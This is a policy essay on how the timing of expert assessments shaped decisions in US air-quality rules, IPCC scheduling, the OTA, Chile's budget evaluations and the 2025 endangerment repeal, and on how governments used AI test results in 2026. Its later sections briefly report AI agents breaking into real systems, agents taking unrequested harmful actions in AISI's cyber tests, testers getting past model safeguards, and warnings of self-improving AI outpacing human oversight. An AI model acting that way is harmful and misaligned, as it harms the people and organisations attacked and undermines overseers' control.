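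In 2008 the EPA set the ozone limit at 75 parts per billion, although the advisory committee had unanimously recommended 60 to 70. The Obama administration planned to tighten it early, but in September 2011 the president stopped the new rule, partly because the next review was due in 2013 and he didn't want states to start work on a limit that might soon change again. The EPA then missed the 2013 date. Environmental groups sued, a federal judge ordered a decision by 1 October 2015, and on that day the EPA set the limit at 70. By then the science assessment was more than two and a half years old.

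The approaching review gave the president a reason to wait, and campaigners could later use the same review date as grounds to sue. The deadline was much of the reason the EPA decided in 2015, but less of the reason for the number it chose. The committee's advice had narrowed the choice to a range, and the administrator took the loosest value in it.

The duty to explain has also had some effect. In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit on fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had advised 13 to 14. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in 2009 because the agency hadn't justified it adequately, and the EPA lowered the limit to 12 in its next review.

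The EPA came closest to finishing its reviews on time in 2020, after the first Trump administration ordered it to complete the ozone and particle reviews by the end of that year. To save time, the agency merged some steps and dismissed the specialist panel that had been helping the committee review particles. The committee told the EPA that it lacked the expertise to do the particle review alone and asked for a panel again. The EPA kept the particle limit at 12, but the next administration reconsidered that decision and lowered the limit to 9 in 2024. As with the drug-review deadlines, officials can meet a deadline by doing less of the work it was meant to ensure.

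### The climate panel and the 2028 stocktake

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and does none of its own. Its authors are volunteers, and its 195 member governments approve the results. The current round, its seventh, will produce separate reports on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions. Separately, the Paris Agreement requires governments to assess their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake, which guides the next national targets. The second stocktake ends at the COP33 climate summit in November 2028.

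IPCC rounds last five to seven years, so they do not stay aligned with the stocktakes. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that the panel noticed this in 2017. A task group considered shortening the rounds to five years, lengthening them to ten with an update halfway, or keeping them at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. The group could not agree on any of these options.

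The first stocktake, which ended in 2023, happened to follow soon after the IPCC's sixth assessment. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief's *Q&A: Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters* that the assessment was critical to the stocktake. IPCC authors attended the workshops, he said, and could push back when governments made weak arguments. Governments at the stocktake then invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its reports with the next stocktake.

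Governments have been arguing since January 2024 about when the IPCC should deliver its next three reports. The European Union, small island states and the least developed countries want all three in 2028. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya want the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later. They argue that overlapping reviews would strain governments with few staff, and that researchers in poorer countries need longer to publish work that the reports could cite. Saudi Arabia and Russia add that the IPCC has a broader purpose than informing the global stocktake.

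Supporters of the 2028 date reply that the IPCC's rules call for coordination with related international meetings, and that the schedule isn't especially tight. Luxembourg said the fair comparison was with the fifth assessment, because the pandemic had delayed the sixth. Carbon Brief's table of past rounds only partly supports this. The fifth assessment took six years from its formal start to its last main report, whereas the leading 2028 plan would allow five years and two months. The fourth took about as long as the 2028 plan would allow, but there was far less research to read. The current round includes only one special report, which frees some time.

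Motives are harder to judge. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clear obstruction but also legitimate concern about inclusion. Kenya, which is short of researchers, and Saudi Arabia, a large oil exporter, back a similar timetable but may have different reasons. The least developed countries reject inclusion as a reason for delay. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* reports that their chair called the delay a betrayal of the countries that most need the science.

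At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four, which Bomzan lists.

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Reports ready before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

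Counting the reports ready by COP33 makes the faster options look more useful than they are. The stocktake started collecting information in November 2026, and its technical phase, when experts and governments examine the evidence, runs from June 2027 to June 2028. Under all four options, only the report on climate science would arrive before that phase ends. The other two could at best inform the political negotiations that follow, and under option 4 the mitigation report would appear about a month before the summit. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three by April 2028, but the IPCC chair's paper already described completion before June as unrealistic.

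Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that even the 2028 dates were rather late, because some governments would complain that they had too little time to absorb such big reports. He thought publication in 2028 would still put much more pressure on countries to agree on ambitious language, but wouldn't change the interests that drive them. Governments without the new reports could use the UN's annual emissions gap reports, or the IPCC's special report on cities, due in 2027. Hare worries that they would also use weaker sources.

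The IPCC's meeting in Addis Ababa ended without agreement on a timetable or a budget, the sixth failure in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A: Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'*. No earlier round had taken more than two years to settle its dates. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that the panel agreed a budget for 2027 at a virtual session in early December but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore. The panel said in a press release that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the climate science report, called the release optimistic, even misleading, because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

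Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said that publishing everything in 2028 required a decision by the end of 2026, because the rival timetables call for different author meetings and review periods during 2027. A decision in March may therefore be too late for the full set to appear in 2028. The panel decides by consensus, so governments that want later reports can delay them by withholding agreement.

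The timing's effect on the stocktake is not yet known, because the stocktake has two years to run. The dispute shows that governments on both sides expect the date to matter, or at least act as if they do. They have fought over the document's delivery for three years, which suggests that they don't plan to ignore it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, and closed it on 29 September 1995. One explanation for the closure is that its reports came too late. A full assessment often took 18 months to two years, and each Congress lasts only two years. If a committee requested an assessment in February of a Congress's first year, the report might arrive in late summer of the second, just before members left to campaign. If the committee asked later, its chair might have changed by the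 time the report was ready.

The Office of Technology Assessment was slow partly by design. Its publication *The OTA Legacy* contrasts the office's deeper, more technical analysis with the rapid information that the Congressional Research Service provided. The office's defenders said that committees had requested the studies, so somebody in Congress wanted each one when it started. They also pointed out that staff briefed committees and testified while a study was under way, and members could use the work before the final report came out.

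The office could also work quickly when necessary. In 1983, after the Reagan administration proposed wider use of lie detectors on federal employees, the office reviewed the evidence within the year and found little scientific support for using them to screen staff. In 1988, Congress banned most private employers from screening staff this way. The report came out in time for the dispute over federal employees, but people remember it for the law passed five years later, so its publication date is a poor guide to its usefulness.

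Still, such successes may have been unusual. The Scientist, a magazine for researchers, wrote after the closure that reports only occasionally had a clear, identifiable effect in Congress. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't show that lateness was the cause. A committee can also ignore a report because it has lost interest or dislikes the findings.

The political explanation fits the events of 1995 better. Republicans had just won both chambers and had promised to shrink government, starting with Congress. According to a fact sheet by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, they ended the office's funding as part of a pledge to cut legislative staff. The office had about 200 employees and a budget of $22 million, and few voters would miss it. Political scientist Bruce Bimber reached a similar conclusion in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). Some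 Republicans also thought the office leaned to the left, especially after it criticised Reagan's missile defence plans. Others, including New York congressman Amo Houghton, fought to save it.

Slow reports were probably not Congress's main complaint, because it could have asked for shorter ones or paid another agency to work faster. Instead, it was cutting the agencies that might have taken over the work. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, had shrunk from at least 5,300 staff to 3,500. The office's head said it lacked the expertise for most of the high-technology reports.

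Congress later asked the auditors to build up a technology assessment team. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening that team and the Congressional Research Service, but did not evaluate reviving the old office (Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020). The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office just by funding it.

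Lateness was therefore a weakness and a convenient argument for closing the office, but probably not the reason it closed. It may have contributed indirectly, because more members might have been willing to defend the office if its reports had visibly decided a few votes each year.

### Chile's programme evaluations

Since 1997, the Budget Directorate (DIPRES) in Chile's finance ministry has hired outside experts to evaluate public programmes in time for the annual budget. The standard evaluation is mostly a desk study by a small panel, which reviews a programme's design, management and results in about four to six months. A full impact evaluation, which compares people in a programme with similar people outside it, can take up to 18 months, which is too long for one budget year.

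The approximate calendar for the standard evaluation is as follows, though the dates of the evaluation work have shifted over the years.

| Period | Evaluation | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| November to December | DIPRES and Congress settle which programmes to evaluate, and DIPRES recruits panels | Congress passes next year's budget |
| January to June | Panels work and submit drafts for comment | The new budget takes effect; ministries later begin preparing their next requests |
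| July to August | Panels finish, and DIPRES discusses the recommendations with ministries | DIPRES negotiates spending with ministries |
| September | Final reports are available to Congress | The government must submit its bill by the 30th |
| October to November | Committees can question officials about the results | Congress has 60 days to decide |

The evaluators choose a method they can finish before the budget date. This limits the depth of the evaluation, since a panel working for five months from existing records can often tell whether a programme is badly run but not whether it works.

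After an evaluation, DIPRES also negotiates a list of commitments with the ministry responsible, each with a deadline, and checks twice a year whether the ministry has kept them. The ministry can bargain over what it promises, but it has to respond to the report. A recommendation that comes too late for one budget can still become a commitment.

In *How to Build M&E Systems to Support Better Government* (2007), Keith Mackay, who advised governments on evaluation at the World Bank, published figures on the recorded effects of evaluations for 2000 to 2005. About 8% of evaluated programmes ended, 5% moved to another institution and 25% were substantially redesigned. Another 38% made larger management changes, and 24% made minor adjustments.

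Those figures came from the finance ministry, which had an interest in showing that its system worked. They also lack a comparison group. DIPRES and Congress may have picked programmes they already doubted, some of which would have closed or changed anyway. The table lists some effect for every evaluation, so readers can't tell which effects came from useful findings and which came from a ministry's wish to have something to report.

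The effect on funding seems weaker. The OECD describes Chile's approach as internationally recognised good practice but says the country still has trouble integrating performance information into its budgeting. DIPRES itself has said that a recurring weakness of evaluation systems, even in advanced countries, is that they have little influence on the central budget authority's decisions. *Chile's Monitoring and Evaluation System, 1994-2010*, a World Bank note on the system's history, warns that Chile's experience isn't necessarily a model for other countries.

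Even a well-timed evaluation can move only a small part of a budget in any year, because salaries, pensions and existing contracts take up most of it. Officials also can't tell from a bad result alone whether to cut a programme's funding or raise it, since the programme may be failing for lack of money. Chile's calendar seems to have led instead to changes in management, which ministries control and few people oppose.

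### The report on greenhouse gases in 2025

In 2009 the EPA issued its endangerment finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and obliged the agency to regulate emissions from new vehicles. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the EPA to submit recommendations within 30 days on whether the finding was lawful and should continue to apply. The EPA published its proposal to repeal the finding on 1 August. The proposal made legal and scientific arguments, and cited a new report claiming that others had overstated the dangers of climate change. The Department of Energy had chosen the five researchers who wrote the report.

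The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government, announced their own review on 7 August. Their studies commonly take a year or more and usually have a government sponsor. They paid for this one themselves and published it 41 days later, on 17 September, five days before the comment period closed.

The committee's 135-page report was also clear that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009 and that later research had settled much of what was then uncertain. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* called it the most powerful critique the EPA received.

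The agency repealed the finding anyway. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced the final rule at the White House on 12 February 2026 and called it the largest deregulatory action in US history, according to EPA's *What They Are Saying* (2026). The rule also removed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The EPA estimates that this will add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions between 2027 and 2055, more than all US transport would emit in four years at the 2022 rate.

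But the final rule gave different reasons and no longer cited the Energy Department's study (Pillion, 2026, *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal*). The EPA now argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions because of global climate change, and that this reading prevented it from resolving the remaining scientific controversies. It also argued that US vehicle standards have no material effect on the climate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the EPA did not include a technical support document, which it has typically used to set out the science behind such findings. The agency also did not put a monetary value on the harm to health and the climate when it estimated the costs of repeal.

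The Academies' report may have helped to push the EPA off its scientific argument, which the agency would have had to defend in court against the country's most prestigious scientific body. E&E News' *Trump guts basis for climate regulation, setting up a courtroom clash* reports that a judge found the Energy Department's group had broken federal rules requiring advisory committees to be balanced and open, which may have been another reason to drop the argument. The EPA's lawyers may also have preferred the legal argument from the start, because later administrations could reverse a scientific judgement but would be bound by a Supreme Court ruling in the agency's favour. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered, and the policy stayed the same regardless.

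The repeal was still in effect in July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service set out ways for Congress to reverse it or write it into law. The Salata Institute, a climate research centre at Harvard, expected litigation to go through the federal appeals court in Washington and probably to the Supreme Court over the coming years. The courts may never need to consider the science if they accept the EPA's reading of the law. If they reject that reading, the EPA would need another basis for repeal, and the Academies' report is already in the official record.

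The 2009 finding is a useful comparison because it involved the same agency, the same statute and much of the same science. Campaigners petitioned the EPA in 1999 to regulate vehicle emissions, and it refused in 2003. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants, so the agency had to consider whether they were dangerous. It relied on existing assessments by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm. Nobody had timed these for the EPA's decision, but they were ready when the court ruling and a new president made the agency willing to use them. The 2025 report reached the EPA in the right month for its decision, but after the president had made his wishes plain.

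### Dates, duties and opposition

| Case | Who fixed the date | What the decision-maker had to do | How contested the decision was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | Congress, then judges | Decide, and explain any departure from scientific advice | Highly |
| Climate panel | Governments fixed the stocktake but can't agree on the reports | Consider the best available science | Highly |
| Technology assessment | Committees and the office, case by case | Nothing | It varied by subject |
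| Chile | The constitution fixed the budget, and DIPRES fitted evaluations to it | Ministries had to agree commitments, but the budget need not follow the findings | Usually little |
| Greenhouse gases | The EPA set the comment deadline | Respond to significant comments | Highly |

A scheduled date seems to help most when opponents of the evidence can't move it. Chile's ministries can't postpone the budget, and the EPA's delays on air quality ended when someone outside the agency could enforce the law. In the IPCC, governments that dislike the date can veto it. The Academies met a deadline that the EPA itself had set, which got their report into the record but gave them no power over the decision.

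The wording of a duty to respond also affects how easily an agency can dismiss evidence. The advisory committee on air quality recommends a specific limit, so an administrator who chooses a different one has to explain why, and a judge can review the explanation. The EPA's duty to answer comments on greenhouse gases was much looser, and the agency could meet it by declaring the science irrelevant to its legal argument. A government with only a general duty to consider evidence is likely to answer unwelcome AI evaluation findings in the same way.

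Evidence can be useful despite opposition. The EPA tightened the ozone and lead limits even though industry fought both hard. But those decisions combined a legal deadline, a duty to explain and a ban on considering cost, so the results can't be attributed to any one of the three alone. Chile's evaluations had weaker legal force and mostly faced weaker opponents. With five cases and at least three possible explanations, many accounts would fit.

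These cases are also a skewed sample, because they are famous for going clearly right or wrong, or because powerful groups fought over them. Historians rarely study a report that reached a ministry in time and changed a clause without controversy. If timing matters most in such quiet decisions, the famous cases will make it look less important than it is. They could also make it look more important, since people retell the story of a report that arrived just before a vote and forget the reports that arrived on time but that nobody read.

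The remedy is a complete list of assessments, as it is for an institute's own recommendations. The 13 air quality reviews form a complete list, but it is short and comes from a single agency. The Office of Technology Assessment's roughly 750 reports would make a better one. A researcher could draw a random sample of these reports, record when each committee needed an answer and when it got one, and look for any effect on the bills that followed.

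## What governments did with AI test results

AI testing has no equivalent of the 13 air quality reviews, because governments have run their own tests for only three years. But in several cases in 2026, a government acted after a test result came out, and the dates of both are known. In the same months, AI agents broke into real computer systems, a researcher resigned with a public warning, and the UK changed its prime minister, so these actions often had other possible causes. To judge whether a result led to an action, it helps to know what officials cited, whether they had already planned the action, and whether it fits the finding better than it fits the other news of those weeks.

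### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. At first only about 50 organisations could use it. The Indian Express reports that AISI was the only government body outside the US among the testers. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

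In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges (self-contained hacking puzzles) and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. One of its simulations has 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the model did better when AISI gave it more computing power. AISI also stressed that it had run the tests under controlled conditions and explicitly told the model what to do.

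| When in 2026 | What officials did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after Anthropic's announcement | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting | Mythos's apparent ability to find software vulnerabilities |
| Within days of AISI's findings | Two UK ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders | AI is rapidly changing the cyber threat |
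| 21 May | President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI testing | It might get in the way of the US lead over China |
| 2 June | Trump signed a revised order | Advanced AI raises new national security considerations |

Bessent and Powell seem to have reacted to Anthropic's announcement rather than to AISI's findings. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* places their meeting soon after the announcement, and their warning concerned the ability Anthropic had described. The meeting would probably have happened without AISI's findings, though these may still have mattered to people who distrusted Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making its product sound powerful.

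The test findings are more likely to have influenced the British letter. Liz Kendall, whose department contains AISI, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, signed it. The letter asked company boards to make cyber security a priority, as the government had before, but didn't require companies to do anything. Like the US cities that improved a letter they already sent, the ministers had their text mostly ready, so the findings could have affected when they repeated the advice without changing it much. Anthropic's announcement could have had the same effect.

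Most accounts of the June order connect it to Mythos. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the alarm in Washington to Anthropic's announcement of the model in particular. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* also cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and concludes that the two releases reshaped the administration's approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no model, developer or test.

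The proposal also became weaker between April and June, even though the evidence had not. An early draft would have made testing mandatory. The May version made it voluntary and gave the government 90 days with a model, which the signed version reduced to 30. Mondaq describes the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. In Kingdon's terms, Mythos helped open a policy window, but politics determined which measures could be adopted.

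The government's dispute with Anthropic complicates this account. Shortly before Anthropic released Mythos to its partners, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use the new review against companies they were in disputes with. But the order covers every leading developer, so it would be a clumsy way to punish one of them, and Anthropic welcomed it.

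### What the US review requires

The June order directed the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

Press reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the period can end much earlier. Anthropic's partners had Mythos for weeks while the public had no access. The order also invites developers to choose the trusted partners together with the government but, as Mondaq points out, sets no criteria for that choice.

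The order has a thin legal basis. Trump relied on his general authority under the Constitution and federal law, and a developer that refused to take part would not violate the order. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order builds significant institutions even though participation is voluntary, and Mondaq argues that it is meant to achieve much the same result as a compulsory review.

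*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) is more critical, describing the review's first eight weeks as informal, with no published criteria or defined timelines. De Mooy thinks developers cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. In that period, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks, and an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Unlike the review, export controls are binding law. The shutdown is probably the same event as the block on foreign access that Business Standard reports, and it is the most forceful government action against an AI model among the events described here. Neither account connects it to a particular test result.

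The officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House planned to discuss it with companies on 4 August. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, so outsiders could not tell whether it had led to a working review.

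Secrecy also makes tests harder to plan, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't easily tell whether to set aside 30 days for the government. De Mooy suggests publishing an approximate threshold and keeping the tests themselves classified. US export rules for encryption already work this way, and companies can look up which key lengths make a product subject to the rules.

### GPT-6 Astra before and after release

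AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began to roll it out on 3 September 2026. AISI's findings on simulated attacks by the model became public 25 days later, on 28 September. OpenAI could have received the private results in time for the release, but a member of Parliament who relied on published evidence had to wait those 25 days.

The private channel may be all that matters to a developer, since it can start fixing a flaw as soon as it hears of it. In the spring, AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, The Indian Express reports. Judging how much the Astra tests mattered would require comparing the version AISI tested with the one OpenAI released, and finding out which changes OpenAI had already planned. AISI and OpenAI could do that, but outsiders would have trouble.

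Legislators had much less information. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* describes Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, when Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Andy Burnham about the dangers of AI and a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. In other AI news that day, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and his colleague Evan Hubinger warned that AI could kill all humans. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded to the two researchers by calling for a treaty. AISI's findings on Astra, which might have given this debate firmer evidence, were not published until 19 days later.

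A Cabinet Office spokesperson cited the Astra test that day as a sign that the UK leads the world in AI security. This use was purely symbolic, since the spokesperson relied on the fact that AISI had run the test, not on its results.

AISI may have had good reasons to wait, since developers need time to fix flaws before attackers can read about them, and testers need time to check their analysis. The delay probably made little difference to Parliament in September, because it had no AI bill to amend. Although the findings came too late for anyone to question ministers about the release, they could still inform any future law.

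When a model is released in stages, published test results can still influence the later stages. About 50 organisations had Mythos when AISI published its findings on the model. Anthropic added another 150 on 2 June, which gave anyone who wanted to argue against the expansion several weeks to read the findings first. Astra went to its first users on 3 September with a much broader release planned from the start, which left no comparable interval.

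On 9 October, 11 days after AISI's Astra findings came out, Trump's new AI task force told developers that they must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Real incidents explain this requirement better than simulated ones. Five days before the findings came out, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, as CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports. A reporting rule is an obvious response to a break-in that the public learned about three months late. To make such a rule enforceable, the task force would need a statute or an agency with existing powers.

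Ministers can respond to a test result within a day when it suits them. In early August, AISI disclosed that agents in its own cyber tests had taken unrequested harmful actions, some of them directed at real people and organisations. The next day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that finding such behaviour was exactly what AISI was for, but he didn't propose a new rule. The finding was easy for the government to use because it supported an institution the government already wanted to defend.

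### When testers lose access

AISI can report only on models it has access to. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

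That claim seems to conflict with AISI's testing of Astra before its release. Both could be true if US agencies had finished with Astra before AISI tested it. The policy might also have been looser than the official suggested, or AISI may have received Astra before anyone enforced the policy.

The loss of access is usually given as 17 days, including by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That figure counts from Politico's report on 24 September to the Telegraph's report on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind. But the request came before Politico's report. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, when Davey asked about it, so if access returned on 11 October, AISI went without that model for at least 32 days.

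AISI may not have regained access to every model. On 12 October, Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. But Google makes Gemini, and the reported request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not name the other models, and ministers had never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely.

The June order only partly explains the request. Its 30-day period ends when a developer releases a model to other trusted partners, and Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations. The clause on choosing partners explains the request better, because the government could advise a developer not to choose AISI, but that clause is also voluntary. The request therefore seems to have depended on the companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, perhaps more so after the 19-day shutdown.

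A rule that the US tests first would lengthen the time AISI needs before a release, even if AISI always got to test afterwards. AISI's full sequence of tests takes about a month. If it could start only after a 30-day US review, a developer would have to hold a model back for about 60 days to complete both before release, compared with about 30 if they ran at the same time. Few developers would wait that long voluntarily, so AISI would more likely run only its quick automated tests or publish its findings after the release.

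LBC credits Narayan's lobbying for the reversal. That may be right, but the administration was also becoming more open to safety measures, and its task force had announced the reporting rule two days before the Telegraph's story. US agencies may also have finished with the models they cared about. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told MPs in September that trusted relationships let AISI test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". The following weeks showed how much those relationships depend on a third party. Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

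### Money for the testers

AISI's annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to AP's figures. The usual comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the British government's total backing for AISI against a single year of CAISI's funding. The New York Times made this comparison in May, with £360 million (about $480 million) for AISI and about $10 million for CAISI, a ratio of 48 to 1. AISI's extra money pays for people who can test a model by hand for weeks. It had about 100 staff in the spring and could pay most of them up to £145,000 a year, although many had turned down far more from AI companies.

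More money may also have followed the 2026 results. The Budget of 28 October provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI will get only part of this, so the full amount can't be added to its £360 million.

The Astra tests could have influenced this funding, but only if officials learned the results privately. AISI had finished testing before 3 September, while the Treasury was still accepting submissions, but the findings were published 19 days after the submission deadline. Hardly anyone in government needed the Astra tests to see a case for cyber defence that autumn, however. The strongest evidence of influence would be a draft budget request from August that asked for less money.

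The UK's testers were better funded than those in the US, but this did not give the UK more control over the models. In these months the UK mainly responded with letters, speeches and spending, while the US government shut down one company's models and persuaded others to hold theirs back. The US could do this with a small testing centre, and probably could have done it with none, because the developers are American. A larger budget doesn't extend British jurisdiction, though it can help AISI get quicker and deeper results.

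### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026, AISI sent Burnham a four-page letter about the risks of advanced AI. The next day he cited it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees and question the prime minister a few times a year. The government published the letter that afternoon.

AISI's main concern in the letter was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. It told Burnham that this had "come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. It also wrote that it had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports a further warning that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun.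 If so, governments that wait for a test to detect it might act too late to prevent it.

By contrast, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a technical report that pools two years of test results, lets readers see what AISI measured. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release about it, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gave success rates for particular tasks and said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The press release also reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

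The letter is bleaker but consistent with this. The press release also acknowledged that testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way, and the letter was mostly about systems that don't exist yet. A specialist can dispute a success rate in the press release by repeating the test, but the letter's central claim is a judgement about where several trends lead, so readers have to decide whether AISI's staff are good at making such judgements.

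AISI hedged that claim heavily. The sentence Burnham read to the committee, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, begins "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" and says that capabilities "could" outpace oversight, with "potentially" significant consequences. Burnham kept these hedges, but 10 Downing Street's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, left out the high uncertainty and stated without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The experiments with officials suggest that many readers would have paid little attention to the uncertainty anyway, but leaving it out made it harder to notice.

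Burnham's office announced or restated a long list of measures on the same occasion.

| Measure | Already under way before the letter? | Legal duty on AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| A Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Apparently new, though the AI minister already sat at the Cabinet table | No |
| A "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20 countries | Partly, since Burnham had made AI his G20 priority in September | No |
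| AISI's details of new international standards, before the next G20 meeting in Miami | Unclear | No |
| AISI's help for other countries and for companies | Partly, since it already worked with both | No |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Yes, it was already before Parliament | Not as developers |
| An amendment promising to review whether the bill should cover government services | Apparently new | No |
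| £500 million from the Budget | Yes, since October | No |
| National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December | Almost certainly | No |

The compact would have four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents openly, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and AI should serve good purposes. These principles are not yet binding, but a government could fairly easily turn the reporting and independent checks into law.

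One day is very little time to design a Cabinet committee and a diplomatic programme, and Burnham had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before AISI sent its letter. He or his staff had therefore probably chosen most of the measures already, and the letter gave him a public reason for them. That would make his use of the letter mainly symbolic, but AISI may have influenced the choices earlier. Burnham's office said that he had talked with AISI in the preceding days, so the letter may have been a public version of advice he had already taken. AISI or Downing Street seems to have timed the letter to fit the date of the committee hearing.

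Several other events could explain the announcements. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and Burnham thought AI tools had probably assisted it. AI-assisted attacks in November had outnumbered those in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The Bank of England had just flagged risks from frontier models, and the National Cyber Security Centre had warned of an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

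The bill, its amendment and the action plan deal with cyberattacks, so the attack on the department is enough to explain their prominence without AISI's letter. The guardrail on human control has little to do with that attack but closely matches the letter, so AISI probably influenced what Burnham said about control, through either the letter or earlier conversations. But nearly all the measures that came with money, legal duties or a firm publication date were about cyber security, where the government already had plans and had recently faced an emergency.

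The change of prime minister is harder to allow for. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become prominent since he took office in July. Under Keir Starmer, AISI's findings on Mythos had led to little public action beyond a letter to company boards. Starmer had a channel to the testers through his AI adviser, Jade Leung, who was also AISI's chief technology officer. Burnham may simply care more about the subject. But he also had seven more months of evidence and incidents, and it's impossible to say how Starmer would have reacted to them.

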